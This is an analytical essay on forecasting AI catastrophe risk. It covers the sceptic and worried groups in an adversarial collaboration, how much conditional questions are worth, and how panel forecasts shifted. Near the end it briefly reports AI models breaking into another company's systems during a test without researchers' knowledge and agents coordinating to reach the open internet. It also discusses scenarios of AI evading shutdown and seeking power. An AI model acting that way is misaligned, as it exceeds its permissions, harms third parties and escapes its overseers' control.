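The worried group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times at the end. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the stronger response to AI risk from governments and the public since the release of GPT-4 that spring. One of the three went from 60% to 30%.

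Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. In a final survey, each group's list of the other side's best arguments largely matched the other side's own list. The sceptics had also read the case for concern and questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

### What kept the two groups apart

Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. But the sceptics thought that the remaining tasks, robotics and the spread of the technology through society would take much longer. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group.

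The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a thousand years and a wider set of harms. The table gives each group's median probability of an outcome such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being.

| AI causes such an outcome | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
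| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

Timing explains only part of the disagreement. Many sceptics also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that give them a reason to kill everyone, or that they would be able to do it. These sceptics expected society to respond to early signs of danger.

These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group began from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The worried group was also readier to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

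Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* interpreted this differently. One suggested that the worried group relies on theory because it predicts a break with history and so has no past cases to cite. Another replied that a long argument that fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not strong enough. That reply is less convincing because the superforecasters have a worse record on AI than on other subjects. In the 2022 tournament, they underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did.

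### What an answer is worth

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates. The value of such a question is how far a person expects the answer to move their forecast. This is the average of the shifts that the possible answers would cause, weighted by the probability of each answer.

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it does not, it will fall to 15.7%. Her expected change is

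0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 = 5.6 percentage points.

The upward and downward parts are equal, at 2.8 points each, because a coherent person can't expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. If Alice expected to be more worried in 2030, she should be more worried now. For the same reason, a sceptic at 0.1% can't believe there is more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise their estimate to 1%.

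Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would move Alice by an expected 32 points, so this question is worth about a sixth of the maximum. The study itself measured a move from probability *p* to probability *q* as

*q* × log(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) × log[(1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*)],

which gives more weight to proportional changes, such as a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2%. On this measure, Alice's question is worth only 2.1% of the maximum. That was still typical of the worried group's best questions.

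*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to find valuable questions. An interviewer asks an expert to estimate the probability of extinction through AI by 2100, and then to name an event that has at least a 10% chance of happening and would change that estimate a lot. The expert then supposes that the event has happened, or that it hasn't, and names a later event that would matter in that case. The answers form a branching diagram called a conditional tree.

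Interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions. Eight forecasters, nearly all of them official superforecasters, then rated the questions. The most valuable question, at 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response will be ineffective. The second, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems will take basic freedoms from part of a country's population by 2030, for example by freezing people's assets for over a year. Of ten popular questions from forecasting websites, the best scored only 0.28%, and one about when machines will match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

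These ratings come from eight people making quick guesses about remote events, so the exact scores don't mean much. But they suggest that a sceptic would learn little about the danger from the answers to popular questions about AI progress. The experts in the study cared more about advanced capabilities and whether developers had aligned AI.

### Which questions mattered to each group

The adversarial collaboration found a similar split. The table shows six of its most valuable questions and, in the last row, one about mathematics. Each cell gives the group's median probability of the event, followed by its median estimates of the risk if the event happens and if it does not. The medians can come from different people, so the numbers in a cell may not be consistent with each other.

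| Event by 2030 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%: 6% or 32% | 3%: 0.10% or 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5%: 40% or 19% | 2%: 0.20% or 0.12% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%: 25% or 23% | 1%: 1.0% or 0.10% |
| The 2022 superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 30%: 28% or 17% | 5%: 1.0% or 0.02% |
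| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%: 25% or 25% | 20%: 0.75% or 0.19% |
| AI heavily influences an election on its own initiative | 2%: 20% or 21% | 0.3%: 1.0% or 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematical problems | 10%: 20% or 24% | 20%: 0.12% or 0.10% |

For each group, the most valuable question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. This is reasonable, because those people would presumably have seen new evidence. But the median sceptic would not revise their estimate if alignment researchers changed their minds, so such a change could widen the gap between the groups' estimates.

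The question about METR did the most to narrow the gap between opponents. In a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2% and a worried participant, Yael, put it at 22.9%. If METR reports these abilities, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5%, and if not, it will fall to 19.4%. Blake's will stay near 0.2% either way. Averaged over both answers, the gap shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly 5%. It shrinks only if METR doesn't report them, so the two estimates can't converge before the end of 2030.

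### Answers by late 2026

The mathematics question is the clearest example of a question answered early. It covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on two famous lists, and in November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely by 2030, but they had said it would hardly affect their estimates of the risk. The worried group's median estimate was even slightly lower if AI succeeded. A major advance in AI can therefore leave the disagreement about catastrophe unchanged.

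Another question is close to being answered. The sceptics gave a 19% chance, and the worried group 33%, that AI would forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters by 2030. AI systems have since roughly matched the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, though that is easier than beating a team. If AI beats the team by 2030, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk will be 0.2%, compared with 0.1% if it doesn't.

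Events in the summer of 2026 are relevant to more valuable questions. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that during a test its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without the researchers' knowledge. According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek, hundreds of AI agents had also coordinated to reach the open internet.

These incidents don't settle the question about METR, because that question also requires AI to copy itself and evade shutdown in realistic conditions. They come closer to meeting the conditions of another of the sceptics' top questions, whether a developer will try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power. Under that question's rules, a system that hacks on its own initiative is seeking power, but the developer must also try to disable or destroy it. The median sceptic gave this a 5% chance of happening by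 2030, and would put the risk at 0.2% if it did.

The other leading questions are still open. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), the public can forecast four of the most informative questions from the interview study and the chance of extinction given each answer.

### A biological forecast overtaken by events

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI models could match a team of expert virologists on a test of practical problem-solving. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached that level in April 2025.

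Because the forecast was conditional, anyone who trusted the experts could move from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as the test result came out, without asking them again. The experts had also estimated that a set of safeguards would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%, so governments also had measures they could act on.

But the early result is also a reason to doubt the 1.5%. The experts may have imagined that a model able to pass the test in the 2030s would have many other abilities too. If o3 passed without them, passing is a weaker sign of risk than the experts assumed. The absence of such an epidemic since April 2025 can't show which rate is right, because twenty months without one were about 97.5% likely at the higher rate and 99.5% likely at the lower.

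### Whether people update as they said they would

A conditional forecast is only useful if people follow it when the condition comes true, and the adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt that they will. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet during the same two months several of them lowered their estimates substantially because politicians had begun to pay attention.

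Their conditional forecasts also changed when they had more time to think. The organisers asked how high the risk would be if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median answer was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, which was lower than their median if no such disasters occurred. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some may have expected the disasters to frighten governments into action, while others may have seen them as proof that AI was out of control.

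The expert panel LEAP gives a better view of how beliefs change. In its first wave, in summer 2025, members forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question nine months later and compared the answers of members who took part both times.

| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
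|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 without any organised debate. The two groups now also nearly agree about AGI. Both give a median probability of 80% that it will arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. The public's estimates changed less, so the gap between the public and the experts grew.

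This convergence is about AI's importance. We can't yet tell from the panel's catastrophe forecasts whether opinions about danger have also converged, because the panel made those forecasts in May and June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the summer's incidents. The weekly forecasts by AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) began only in September, and a change in them would not show that any person had changed their mind.

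The superforecasters' older answers suggest a way to test whether their extinction estimates fit their newer AGI dates. In the 2022 tournament, their median for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.38%. In a later survey, it was 1% on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. The dates superforecasters gave in 2026 imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 (half of 80%). For someone who held both views, AGI by 2047 would alone contribute a 0.4% risk of extinction, slightly more than the whole tournament estimate, and AGI that arrives later would add to it. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys had different participants and defined AGI differently. If the 2022 participants now expect AGI this early but have not raised their estimates of extinction, they should be able to explain why.

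Individuals' estimates still differ widely. In November 2026 Nikola Jurkovic, who had co-written METR's October review of Anthropic, warned of a 50% risk to humanity by 2030, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026). That is more than 150 times the LEAP experts' median for a global catastrophe by the same year. It is consistent with the METR review, which judged only that the risk from the July models had been low.

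### Two readings of lasting disagreement

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from identical beliefs can't knowingly disagree. Once each knows the other's probability, and each knows that the other knows, their probabilities must be the same. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting beliefs is doubtful in practice. Two people who begin from different beliefs can share all their evidence and still disagree without either being irrational.

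On this reading, the gap can still close, but perhaps not smoothly. Suppose a sceptic at 0.12% and a worried person at 20% agree about what each new piece of evidence means. An alarming piece is ten times as likely to appear if AI is heading for a catastrophe as if it is not, and a reassuring piece is a tenth as likely.

| Evidence | Sceptic | Worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Two reassuring pieces | 0.001% | 0.25% |
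| None | 0.12% | 20% |
| One alarming piece | 1.2% | 71% |
| Two alarming pieces | 11% | 96% |
| Four alarming pieces | 92% | 99.96% |

The first alarming piece of evidence widens the gap between their estimates from 20 to 70 percentage points, even though both people respond to it correctly. They agree again only after a lot of evidence, and in the alarming case that much evidence might come too late. A few years of disagreement therefore don't prove that either estimate is baseless.

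The other reading is that the estimates aren't grounded in anything. In the table, both people agree about what the evidence means, but the participants in the adversarial collaboration often did not. More evidence won't bring people's estimates together if they disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk. When the participants considered a year of global economic growth above 15% by 2070, ten said that it would make them more worried about AI, eight less worried, and four neither. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign of how dangerous AI had become.

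*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, offers an explanation. It describes a die with one side that certainly has a star and three more that might. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6, and nothing known about the die favours one value in that range over another. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance dominates AI risk, and recommends reporting both limits instead of one probability. A sceptic and a worried person might then agree on the limits and differ only in how they treat what nobody knows.

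The evidence so far is mixed. Political news in 2023 and AI progress since 2025 changed people's forecasts. But the clearest convergence is on how important AI will be, and estimates of how likely it is to kill people have shown no comparable movement.

The participants' conditional forecasts allow a fairer test at the end of 2030. If METR and similar groups have found no AI that can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, Yael's estimate should have fallen to about 19%, unless other news has pushed it up. If it hasn't fallen and Yael can't name such news, the original 22.9% probably didn't depend on the evidence.
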